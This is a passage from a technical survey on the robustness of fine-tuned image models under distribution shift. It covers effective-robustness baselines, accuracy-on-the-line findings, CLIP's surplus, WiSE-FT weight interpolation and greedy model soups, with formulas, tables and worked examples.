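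Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, restate this experimental finding as a theorem that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model remain in its basin. From this they derive that any two such models have linear mode connectivity. Their proof describes a basin as a connected region of low loss, then assumes that it is approximately convex locally, so that the straight line between the models stays inside. This assumes what needs proving, because a connected region can curve, and a straight line between two points in it can then pass through higher loss.

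It is hard to show that two models share a convex basin. A barrier on the line between them rules it out, but the absence of a barrier on that one line does not prove it. Lanzillotta and Hofmann found large convex regions around trained networks, but they constructed these regions so that outputs on a given dataset barely change within them, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change the outputs.

Yang and colleagues also measured accuracy along the path they needed, which runs between two versions of a Qwen3 language model with 4 billion weights. One version answers directly and the other reasons at length first. On five sets of maths problems, the direct version averaged 78.4% and the reasoning version 88.2%. Models 30%, 50% and 70% of the way from the direct version to the reasoning version averaged 81.0%, 85.3% and 89.9%. Interpolation worked well for this pair, whether or not the theorem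 holds in general.

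## Measuring robustness and the cost of fine-tuning, from 2020

A flat path between two models shows only that the models along it work on the data used to measure the loss. To find out which is more robust, we must also compare their accuracy on shifted data. This comparison can mislead, because a model that is better at the task in general usually does better on shifted data too.

Taori and colleagues give the example of one model with 80% accuracy on the reference data and 75% on shifted data, and another with 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy falls by 14 percentage points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first.

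### Effective robustness

To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues compare a model's accuracy on shifted data with what ordinary models of the same reference accuracy achieve. They define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f))

Acc_ref and Acc_shift are the model's accuracies on the reference and shifted data. The baseline β gives the shifted accuracy expected at a given reference accuracy. It comes from a straight line fitted to the two accuracies of 78 classifiers trained on ImageNet alone, without any special measures for robustness.

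They fitted the line on logit-scaled axes, which replace each accuracy a with logit(a) = ln(a/(1 − a)). A straight line in ordinary percentages would eventually pass below 0% or above 100%, and the logit scale avoids this by stretching both ends. An increase from 98% to 99%, which halves the number of errors, is much larger on this scale than an increase from 50% to 51%.

If the baseline is logit(shift) = logit(ref) − 1, a model with 80% reference accuracy has logit(0.8) = ln 4 = 1.386, and subtracting 1 leaves 0.386. Its expected accuracy on the shifted data is therefore 1/(1 + e^(−0.386)), or about 59.5%. If it scores 70%, it has a surplus of 10.5 points. With the same baseline, the first model in Taori and colleagues' example has a surplus of 15.5 points, while the second scores 0.8 points below its expected 76.8%.

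Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, give a real baseline for ImageNet-V2, the repeat of the ImageNet test set:

logit(V2) = 0.9225 · logit(ImageNet) − 0.4896

An ordinary model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet should score about 64% on ImageNet-V2, and one with 85% should score about 75%. So a new training method that raises ImageNet-V2 accuracy from 64% to 75% may have produced a better classifier without any special robustness.

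A large surplus is not enough to make a model useful. With the simpler baseline above, a model that scores 50% on the reference data and 45% on the shifted data has a surplus of 18 points, but most users would prefer the model with 80% and 70%. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is how much a change to a model raises or lowers its shifted accuracy and requires no baseline.

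### Accuracy on the line

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, including natural and synthetic shifts. The baseline fitted the standard models almost perfectly on ImageNet-V2 and closely on ObjectNet. Under natural shifts, most methods designed to improve robustness raised accuracy little or not at all above the baseline, even when they worked on synthetic shifts.

The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, and even that was unreliable. On ImageNet-V2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the baseline, whereas one trained on 300 million images from Google's JFT collection was 0.2 points below it. Accuracy on ImageNet-A does not follow a single line. Models less accurate than ResNet-50, the network its makers used to select the images, score close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet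 brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern beyond ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on the reference test set against its accuracy on shifted data. The points fell close to a line for several re-collected test sets and for satellite images from later years. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

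The pattern did not hold on Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% reference accuracy scored from 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital.

Miller and colleagues also describe a simple case in which one would expect a line. Two equally common classes have their centres at μ and −μ, and their examples scatter around these centres with spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ chooses the first class when θ·x is positive. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/(σ|θ|)), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. Suppose the shift moves the centres to ±(aμ + bΔ), where Δ is a random direction, and changes the spread to cσ. Then

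Φ⁻¹(Acc_shift) = (a/c) · Φ⁻¹(Acc_ref) + (b/(cσ)) · (θ·Δ)/|θ|

The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the ends of the accuracy scale much as the logit does. The first term depends on the classifier only through its reference accuracy. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any θ chosen independently of it. The second term is therefore close to zero, and all the classifiers fall near one line. If the pretraining data contain information about the shift, pretraining can break this independence, and a pretrained model can then lie above the line.

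In their experiments, networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images followed the same line as networks trained from random weights. Pretrained networks fine-tuned on wildlife camera photographs followed a different line.

### CLIP's surplus and its loss in fine-tuning

Zero-shot CLIP stood out in 2021 because it scored well above the baseline. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, list scores of 63.4% on ImageNet and 56.0% on ImageNet-V2 for one of OpenAI's CLIP models. The baseline above predicts 50.4% on ImageNet-V2, so this model scored about 5.5 points higher than predicted.

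Andreassen and colleagues found that a CLIP model with a new last layer trained on ImageNet had no surplus on ImageNet-V2. They also applied a conventional classifier pretrained on JFT to ImageNet by matching class names, without fine-tuning, and found a surplus similar to zero-shot CLIP's. A model can therefore have a surplus without being trained on captions.

To see when the surplus disappears, they fine-tuned networks pretrained on JFT and measured both accuracies after every epoch. The surplus on ImageNet-V2 peaked partway through fine-tuning and was gone by the end. Part of it remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks trained from random weights had no significant surplus at any stage. Larger and more varied pretraining datasets gave higher peaks.

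In these experiments, reference and shifted accuracy both rose while the surplus shrank. For example, a model with 60% accuracy on ImageNet and a surplus of 5 points scores 52% on ImageNet-V2. If fine-tuning raises its ImageNet accuracy to 80% and removes the surplus, it scores 69% on ImageNet-V2. If it had kept the surplus, it would score 74%.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse on other data in absolute terms. *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023) reports this for networks that reconstruct medical scans from incomplete measurements. When a network trained on varied scans was fine-tuned on a new dataset, it improved on that dataset but got worse on all the others tested.

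Leaving most of the weights unchanged does not reliably preserve robustness. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven ways of fine-tuning on six kinds of image. Training only the last layer gave the lowest score on shifted data, 61% on average, and training all the weights gave the highest, 73%. Full fine-tuning may have scored higher partly because it learned the task better.

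Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep the surplus. In one experiment, they fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 while continuing to train it on ImageNet examples. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 63%, compared with a fall to 39% without those examples, but it kept no more of its surplus on a re-collected CIFAR-10 test set than it did without them. Maintaining accuracy on the pretraining task was therefore not enough to preserve robustness. Reusing the pretrained last layer and changing the order of easy and hard examples did not preserve it either. Wortsman and colleagues addressed the same problem later that year with WiSE-FT.

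### More than one reference set

CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, so its ImageNet accuracy may be a poor guide to how well it should perform on shifted data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned images. With ImageNet as the reference, the YFCC models mostly appeared more robust on ImageNet-V2. The ImageNet models mostly appeared more robust when the reference was instead a set of held-out YFCC images, which the researchers labelled by matching captions to ImageNet class names.

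Both results have the same cause. A model tends to score lower on a reference set unlike its training data, which lowers the shifted accuracy expected of it and so raises its surplus. Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from both reference sets at once:

logit(β) = w₀ + w₁ · logit(Acc_ref1) + w₂ · logit(Acc_ref2)

They fit the three numbers w₀, w₁ and w₂ to models trained on either dataset or on mixtures of the two. They then repeated the comparison with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, in place of YFCC. For OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION, the average surplus on four shifted sets fell from 22.6 points with ImageNet as the only reference to 1.3 points with both datasets as references, though the surplus on ImageNet-R was still 7.5 points.

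CLIP models are still far more accurate on sketches than ImageNet classifiers with similar ImageNet accuracy. The second reference set changes only how much of that accuracy is expected, but the result weakens the claim that CLIP's training method makes it unusually robust given its training data.

Claims about interpolation are less exposed to this objection because they usually compare models with the same pretraining. The difference in surplus between an interpolated model and the fine-tuned model is

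ρ(θ(α)) − ρ(θ1) = [Acc_shift(θ(α)) − Acc_shift(θ1)] − [β(Acc_ref(θ(α))) − β(Acc_ref(θ1))]

If the two models have the same reference accuracy, the second bracket is zero for any baseline. The first bracket is the gain in raw accuracy. It does not depend on the baseline, but it can be too high if someone chose α using the same test set.

When the baseline uses two reference sets, it cancels out of a comparison between models only if their accuracies match on both sets. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned their LAION models on ImageNet, with and without WiSE-FT. With ImageNet as the only reference, WiSE-FT had an average surplus of 8.3 points, and plain fine-tuning was 1.3 points below the baseline. With both references, the surpluses were 4.7 points for WiSE-FT and 2.0 for plain fine-tuning. WiSE-FT's advantage shrank from 9.6 points to 2.7, probably because the interpolated models kept more of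 their accuracy on LAION-like images. WiSE-FT still had the higher average on each of the four shifted sets, and the same was true for models pretrained on YFCC. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about WiSE-FT, because it is unclear what should count as the training distribution of an averaged model.

### Pretraining data that resemble the test sets

Sketches differ from ImageNet's photographs, but a model pretrained on web images was probably trained on many of them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was about 35% on sketches with no similar image in LAION and up to 69% on those with a duplicate.

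This suggests that CLIP might score well because its training data contains images similar to the test images. To test this, they combined ImageNet's training images with a reduced version of LAION containing about 200 million images. For each test sketch, they removed every training image that resembled it more closely than the most similar ImageNet image did. This removed 8.3 million images, and they trained a new CLIP model on the rest.

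CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8% when close look-alikes of the test images were removed from its training data. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score only about 14%, so close look-alikes explain a small part of CLIP's advantage. However, if a test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but could leave sketches of cats. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how CLIP would do if it had never seen a sketch.

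Such overlap does not invalidate a gain of the interpolated model over the fine-tuned one, since both come from the same pretrained model. But moving back towards θ0 may improve recognition of sketches by restoring what CLIP learned from sketches in pretraining. These test sets can therefore show that interpolation helps on data unlike the fine-tuning data, but not whether it helps on data unlike anything in pretraining.

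### Data without a rising line

Effective robustness also assumes that ordinary models follow a trend relating reference accuracy to shifted accuracy. If a shortcut points to the wrong class in the shifted data, relying on it raises reference accuracy but lowers shifted accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in the Camelyon17 tissue images in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*.

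They started from ten networks trained with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, for between one and ten epochs. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher reference accuracy did worse at the new hospital. The pattern became clearer when they used a training method that pushes copies of the last layer to rely on different features. It disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the ordinary versions trained for ten epochs, which may explain why earlier studies missed it. They also found inverse correlations, of varying strength, in four of five other datasets.

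Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that, like shortcuts, noisy data combined with nuisance features (those that carry no useful information about the answer) can be enough to reverse the correlation.

Where reference and shifted accuracy don't follow a stable linear trend, a model's accuracy above the trend line means little, but raw accuracies remain comparable. Interpolation could also help where the trend is reversed, since giving up some reference accuracy might raise shifted accuracy. Whether moving the weights towards θ0 has this effect depends on what the pretrained model learned, so one has to measure it.

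A shifted test set can be a poor test for shortcuts if models' accuracy on it correlates strongly and positively with their accuracy on the original distribution. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shifted test set reliably exposes shortcuts, and show that this correlation should not appear under those conditions. Most of the popular test sets they examined have this correlation. A gain from interpolation on a set like ImageNet-V2, where the correlation is nearly perfect, is therefore weak evidence that interpolation removes a model's reliance on shortcuts.

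The line can also hide opposite trends within one test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality and tested them on about 71,000 images from another hospital system. Reference and shifted accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 across the models. The researchers then searched for a subset of the shifted images with the lowest possible correlation, and found one with 55,000 images (77%) where the correlation was −0.60.

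Because they searched for a reversal, finding one is less surprising than it would be in a subset chosen in advance. But they measured the correlation on models they had not used in the search, and random subsets kept the positive trend. The size of the reversing subset varied widely, and in PACS, with sketches as the missing domain, it was only about 6% of the images.

Raw accuracy over a whole test set can therefore rise even if accuracy falls on most of the set. If interpolation lowered accuracy by 2 points on 77% of the X-rays and raised it by 10 points on the rest, overall accuracy would rise by about 0.8 points.

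## Mixing pretrained and fine-tuned weights, 2021

Andreassen and colleagues had tried several ways of fine-tuning a model without losing its surplus robustness, and none of them worked. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned in the usual way and then changed the weights. Their method is called WiSE-FT, for "weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning".

### The procedure

For a CLIP model and a classification task, WiSE-FT has four steps:

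1. Build a last layer, W0, from the caption vectors of the task's classes, multiplied by CLIP's learned scaling factor.
2. Attach W0 to the pretrained image encoder. The weights of the encoder and of W0 together are θ0.
3. Fine-tune from θ0 on the task's training images with the cross-entropy loss, which gives θ1. In the main experiments this changes every weight and takes ten epochs, with a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵.
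4. Compute (1 − α)θ0 + αθ1 for every weight, including those of the last layer. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 for developers who know nothing about the shifted data.

Fine-tuning starts from W0 rather than a random last layer, so both endpoints have a working last layer with the same classes in the same order.

Fine-tuning can also change the last layer alone, from W0 to W1, while the image encoder stays fixed. Averaging weights is then identical to averaging outputs. If g(x) is the encoder's vector for image x, the logits of the interpolated model are

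g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W0 + αW1] = (1 − α)g(x)ᵀW0 + αg(x)ᵀW1

The right-hand side is the average of the two models' logits. Suppose an image's vector is (1, 2) and fine-tuning changes the column for lemon from (3, 1) to (1, 3). The lemon logit is 5 before fine-tuning and 7 after, and the averaged column, (2, 2), gives 6, the average of 5 and 7. When fine-tuning also changes the encoder, the equality no longer holds exactly, because the encoder's output is not linear in its weights.

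### Scores on ImageNet and five shifted sets

Most of the experiments used CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, a large version of CLIP that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, that Wortsman and colleagues reported for it in 2021. "Last layer" and "all weights" refer to which weights fine-tuning changed.

| Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Average of five shifts |
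|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned, last layer | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| Fine-tuned, all weights | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| α = 0.5, last layer | 83.7 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 63.0 | 70.7 | 79.7 | 75.9 |
| α = 0.5, all weights | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

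Fine-tuning all the weights raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.6 points but lowered average accuracy on the shifted sets by 4.8 points. Accuracy rose on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet, but fell on the other four shifted sets. A model with weights halfway between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights was 8.3 points more accurate than the fine-tuned model on the shifted sets, and slightly more accurate on ImageNet.

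A baseline for these numbers is to keep both models and, for each image, use the fine-tuned one with probability α and the zero-shot one otherwise. Its expected accuracy is (1 − α)Acc(θ0) + αAcc(θ1), which at α = 0.5 is 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifted sets. This works with any two models, so interpolation is only interesting if it does better. The interpolated model at α = 0.5 was better by 5.4 points on ImageNet and 5.9 points on the shifted sets.

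Wortsman and colleagues summarise their results in two observations. The first is that, on ImageNet and each of the five shifted sets, the interpolated model was at least as accurate as this random choice at every α:

Acc((1 − α)θ0 + αθ1) ≥ (1 − α)Acc(θ0) + αAcc(θ1)

This is close to saying that there is no barrier between the models, measured by accuracy instead of loss. The second is that, for each of the six test sets, some α makes the interpolated model at least as accurate as the better endpoint.

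The second observation is more surprising. With all weights fine-tuned, the halfway model beat both endpoints on all six sets, though only by 0.4 points on ImageNet-R. A halfway model with 82% on ImageNet and 72% on the shifted sets would also beat the random choice, but it would be less accurate than the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and the zero-shot model on the shifted sets. With only the last layer fine-tuned, the actual halfway model was 1.5 points worse than the fine-tuned model on ImageNet.

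These results are empirical, and no theorem guarantees that they hold for other models. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that the gains may occur because the two models make different errors, but they consider the shape of the loss landscape between the models an open problem.

### What the mixing coefficient trades off

If we plot ImageNet accuracy horizontally and average accuracy on the shifted sets vertically, moving α from 0 to 1 traces a curve. The curve starts at the zero-shot model on the left, rises to the right, then bends down towards the fine-tuned model. Choosing randomly between the two models would give a straight line between the same two points.

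| α | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifts (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 76.6 | 73.3 |
| 0.2 | 83.2 | 76.7 |
| 0.35 | 85.7 | 77.4 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.6 | 87.1 | 76.0 |
| 0.8 | 86.9 | 73.3 |
| 0.9 | 86.7 | 71.2 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 68.6 |

(The zero-shot average is 0.1 lower than in the previous table because Wortsman and colleagues report slightly different zero-shot scores in the two places.)

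For this model, ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the shifted sets trade off only in the middle of the range. Below α = 0.35, increasing α improves both. Above about 0.7, decreasing α improves accuracy on the shifted sets without lowering ImageNet accuracy. Raising α from 0.35 to 0.6 gains only 1.4 points on ImageNet and loses 1.4 on the shifted sets. Even a small move back from the fine-tuned model, to α = 0.9, gains 2.6 points on the shifted sets.

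The best α also depends on the shift. It is 0.5 for ImageNet-V2, but between 0.2 and 0.3 for ImageNet-R, where the fine-tuned model is much worse than the zero-shot one. These values come from the test sets, so a developer without shifted data could not have picked them.

### Learning rates that look alike on ImageNet

A developer could keep more of the pretrained model by fine-tuning with a lower learning rate. Wortsman and colleagues tested this on CLIP ViT-B/16, a smaller model. Training for ten epochs at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ produced models whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift. Increasing the rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ raised ImageNet accuracy by 5 points and cut accuracy under shift by 8, so choosing the learning rate by ImageNet accuracy can favour a less robust model.

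ImageNet accuracy can't show such a difference because it depends only on the network's predictions on ImageNet-like photographs. Two sets of weights can produce the same predictions on nearly all of those photographs but different predictions on sketches. A higher learning rate tends to move the weights further from θ0, which allows larger changes in the network's predictions on other images.

Published baselines show the same thing. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on the same ViT-B/16 model. Its ordinary fine-tuned baseline, taken from another study, has 81.3% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as the 2021 model. Averaged over the shifted sets other than ObjectNet, the baseline has 59.1% accuracy and the 2021 model has 54.9%.

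Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned small CLIP models on tasks such as classifying land use in satellite images (EuroSAT), then measured how much of CLIP's original zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 remained. When all the image encoder's weights were trainable on EuroSAT, the share remaining fell from 55.0% at the lowest learning rate to 3.7% at the highest. Among EuroSAT runs within two points of the best validation accuracy, one kept 24.0% and another kept 56.9%.

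Xia also compared the encoder's intermediate values before and after fine-tuning. The runs in which these values changed most were nearly always the ones that forgot most, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between similarity and retained accuracy. This fits the explanation above, but it is a correlation, and CIFAR-100 is a different task rather than a shifted version of the same one.

### Early stopping, penalties and distillation

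Interpolation made the choice of learning rate less important. The model trained at 3 × 10⁻⁵ was not robust, but by interpolating from it, Wortsman and colleagues could reach combinations of accuracy on ImageNet and under distribution shift at least as good as those from any other setting they tried. Lower learning rates, fewer epochs and early stopping all gave models below the WiSE-FT curve. Among the alternatives, only moving averages of the weights reached it.

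A penalty on distance from θ0 might seem equivalent to interpolation. It adds λ|θ − θ0|² to the fine-tuning loss, where λ sets its strength. Suppose the loss for a single weight is h(θ − θ1)²/2, where h measures how sharply the loss rises away from θ1. With the penalty, the minimum moves to

θ = (1 − α)θ0 + αθ1, with α = h/(h + 2λ)

So in this simple case the penalty does interpolate, but with a different α for each weight. Weights that strongly affect the fine-tuning loss have a large h and stay near θ1, while the others return most of the way to θ0. In the ImageNet experiments, the penalty worked less well than a single α for all weights at every λ tested, though it might be expected to work better. The simple case assumes a quadratic loss and weights that don't interact, and neither assumption holds for a deep network.

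The choice of what to penalise seems to matter. Morelli and colleagues penalised changes in the image encoder's output vectors instead of changes in its weights, and scored 82.8% on ImageNet and 64.5% on average over four shifted sets. With the same CLIP model, WiSE-FT scored 81.7% and 64.4% in 2021 at α = 0.5. At the values of α that gave its best ImageNet accuracy, 82.6%, it averaged at most 62.8% on the shifted sets. The penalty therefore beat the 2021 curve at that level of ImageNet accuracy. Some of the difference may come from the fine-tuning recipe, since the 2021 curve ends at a less robust fine-tuned model. Morelli and colleagues' own method, which penalises changes in interpretable features of the output vectors, scored 82.9% and 64.6%.

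Distillation trains the fine-tuned model to match the zero-shot model's outputs as well as the correct labels. Wortsman and colleagues compared it with WiSE-FT only for fine-tuning the last layer, where each run takes little compute. None of the alternatives tested in that setting, including distillation and four kinds of regularisation, did better than interpolation. A penalty on distance from W0 usually did slightly worse than distillation.

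They also compared WiSE-FT with CoOp, which keeps CLIP's weights fixed and trains the caption inputs. With 16 training images per class, CoOp scored 71.7% on ImageNet and 47.9% on ImageNet Sketch. The halfway model scored 72.4% and 49.7% with all weights fine-tuned, and 73.0% and 49.1% with only the last layer fine-tuned.

### Further datasets and other pretrained models

Wortsman and colleagues repeated the test on six other natural shifts. Two consist of video frames, two are re-collected versions of CIFAR-10's test set, and the last two come from WILDS, a collection of realistic shifts. In FMoW, models classify satellite images from later years and are scored by their accuracy in the worst region. In iWildCam, models identify animals photographed by automatic cameras at new locations and are scored by macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally.

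| Shifted test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 |
| YTBB-Robust | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 |
| FMoW | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| iWildCam | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 |

The halfway model was better than the fine-tuned one on all six, by 1.7 to 23.2 points, and lost at most 0.3 points on the reference data. The largest gains, on the video sets, recovered only part of the large loss in accuracy that fine-tuning had caused. The halfway model was still worse there than the zero-shot model, by 6.1 points on YTBB-Robust. The WILDS results are more surprising, because mixing in a model with very low accuracy improved a much better one.

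Interpolation also improved accuracy on the reference distribution. At α = 0.5, accuracy was higher than after ordinary fine-tuning on all seven datasets tested: ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and collections of textures, food, scenes and cars. It rose from 81.9% to 84.6% on textures and from 98.6% to 99.3% on CIFAR-10, where the number of errors halved. With one training image per class, the zero-shot model was more accurate than one with a fine-tuned last layer, and small values of α worked best. Larger values worked better when there was more data.

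The other pretrained models included ALIGN and BASIC, which, like CLIP, learn from captioned images, and a conventional classifier pretrained on Google's JFT images. For the JFT model, Wortsman and colleagues built the zero-shot last layer by matching 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to JFT classes by hand. For BASIC, they fine-tuned both the image and text encoders. Each cell below gives accuracy on ImageNet, then average accuracy on the five shifted sets.

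| Model | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3 / 58.1 | 81.3 / 53.8 | 81.7 / 63.0 |
| ALIGN | 76.4 / 74.6 | 88.2 / 75.0 | 86.3 / 78.4 |
| JFT classifier | 72.9 / 65.3 | 85.4 / 69.8 | 82.9 / 72.1 |
| BASIC-M | 81.4 / 74.5 | 86.2 / 73.2 | 85.6 / 77.3 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 / 84.1 | 87.5 / 76.3 | 87.9 / 83.4 |

Accuracy under distribution shift was higher than after fine-tuning in every case, so the effect does not depend on CLIP or on training with captions. But α = 0.5 lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.9 points for ALIGN and 2.5 for the JFT classifier. Both did better at α = 0.8, which kept ImageNet accuracy within 0.2 points of the fine-tuned model and still gained about 2 points under shift. For BASIC-L, α = 0.5 was too high. At α = 0.2, it scored 87.5% on ImageNet, matching the fine-tuned model, and 85.0% on the shifted sets, beating the zero-shot model.

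### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tried interpolation on classes that were missing from the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a large CLIP-style model to match photographs of 200 bird species with their names, then tested it on those species and on 348 other bird classes from a different collection. The model could attempt the new classes because it kept its text encoder, which can process any bird's name.

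| α | Trained species (%) | Held-out birds (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 88.8 | 82.9 |
| 0.25 | 90.9 | 83.6 |
| 0.5 | 91.5 | 82.3 |
| 0.75 | 91.4 | 78.1 |
| 1 | 91.1 | 71.6 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 2.2 points on the trained species and lowered it by 11.4 points on the held-out species. At α = 0.5, the model recovered 94% of that loss and was slightly more accurate than the fine-tuned model on the trained species. A second model, fine-tuned on descriptions of the birds as well as their names, behaved similarly. Its accuracy on the held-out species was 83.0% before fine-tuning, 76.0% after, and 82.0% at α = 0.5.

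Onda and colleagues also replaced the names with descriptions such as the colour of a bird's crown. Accuracy on the held-out birds was much lower with descriptions, but for both models it was higher at α = 0.5 than at either endpoint. They conclude that the loss is not necessarily irreversible. Each model was trained only once, from the same pretrained network and on the same images, so the exact figures may not carry over to other cases.

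Xia found a similar recovery, but with a larger loss of accuracy on the fine-tuning task. After fine-tuning on satellite images, CLIP kept 43.9% of its zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, and interpolating halfway raised this to 90.8%. The interpolated model's accuracy on the satellite images was 94.5%, compared with 97.2% for the best fully fine-tuned configuration, which was chosen separately.

Some of the 2021 results have not held up in other settings. On iWildCam with the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16, Morelli and colleagues report a shifted score of 30.8 at α = 0.5, compared with 35.6 for ordinary fine-tuning, and a lower reference score too. Part of the gap probably comes from using different fine-tuning runs. Even their best α scored below ordinary fine-tuning, which should be impossible if both came from the same run, since α = 1 is the fine-tuned model. But *Robust and Efficient Finetuning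 of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) also found that α = 0.5 made fine-tuned models worse on iWildCam, where zero-shot CLIP is weak, and better on DomainNet, where it is strong. On visual question answering, *FRAMES-VQA* (2025) reports that WiSE-FT lowered both reference and shifted accuracy, in a case where fine-tuning had not reduced robustness.

A training method designed for a particular task can also do better than interpolation. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to find videos by the order or timing of events without getting worse at ordinary video search. One part of the training loss teaches the model to tell similar videos apart, and another preserves its general ability. With all weights trainable, this method beat WiSE-FT applied to plain fine-tuning on all but one measure, at equal performance on ordinary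 search. Training without the preserving part and then interpolating gave about the same result as training with it, so the advantage over WiSE-FT came from the part that teaches the model to tell similar videos apart.

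## Averaging several fine-tuned runs, 2022

WiSE-FT averages one fine-tuned model with the pretrained model it came from. Developers usually fine-tune many times, though, because they don't know in advance which learning rate, number of epochs and other settings (hyperparameters) will work best. They measure each model's accuracy on held-out validation data, keep the best model and discard the others. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, proposed averaging the weights of several of these models instead. If S is the set of models to average, the soup's weights are

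θ_S = (1/|S|) Σ θ_i, summed over the models i in S

where |S| is the number of models. A soup costs no more to run than a single model, whereas an output ensemble has to run all its members.

### Uniform and greedy soups

A uniform soup averages every model from the search, so a few bad models can spoil it. A greedy soup chooses its members as follows:

1. Sort the models by validation accuracy, best first, and start with an empty soup.
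2. Take the next model on the list and average its weights equally with those of the models already in the soup.
3. Measure the validation accuracy of this average.
4. Keep the new model if the accuracy is at least as high as before. Otherwise leave it out. The first model always enters, since there is nothing to compare it with.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every model has had one turn, and return the average of the models kept.

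Here is a run with four models and invented validation accuracies:

| Model tried | Its own accuracy (%) | Average tested | Accuracy of the average (%) | Decision |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| A | 80.0 | A | 80.0 | Keep |
| B | 79.6 | A, B | 80.7 | Keep |
| C | 79.1 | A, B, C | 80.5 | Leave out |
| D | 77.8 | A, B, D | 80.9 | Keep |

The result is the average of A, B and D. The procedure adds D even though D is worse than C on its own, because only the accuracy of the average determines whether a model is kept. It doesn't test C again after adding D, so a different order could produce a different soup.

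A greedy soup can't score below its best member on the validation set used to build it, because the best single model goes in first and accuracy can only stay the same or rise after that. The soup could still be worse than that model on other data, such as a test set or a shifted distribution.

### A search with 72 CLIP models

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, 72 times on ImageNet. All runs started from the pretrained image encoder and a last layer already trained on ImageNet. For each run, they randomly chose the learning rate (between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴), the number of epochs (4 to 16), how heavily to alter the training images, and a few other settings. They set aside about 2% of ImageNet's training images for building the greedy soup, because researchers use ImageNet's official validation set as the test set.

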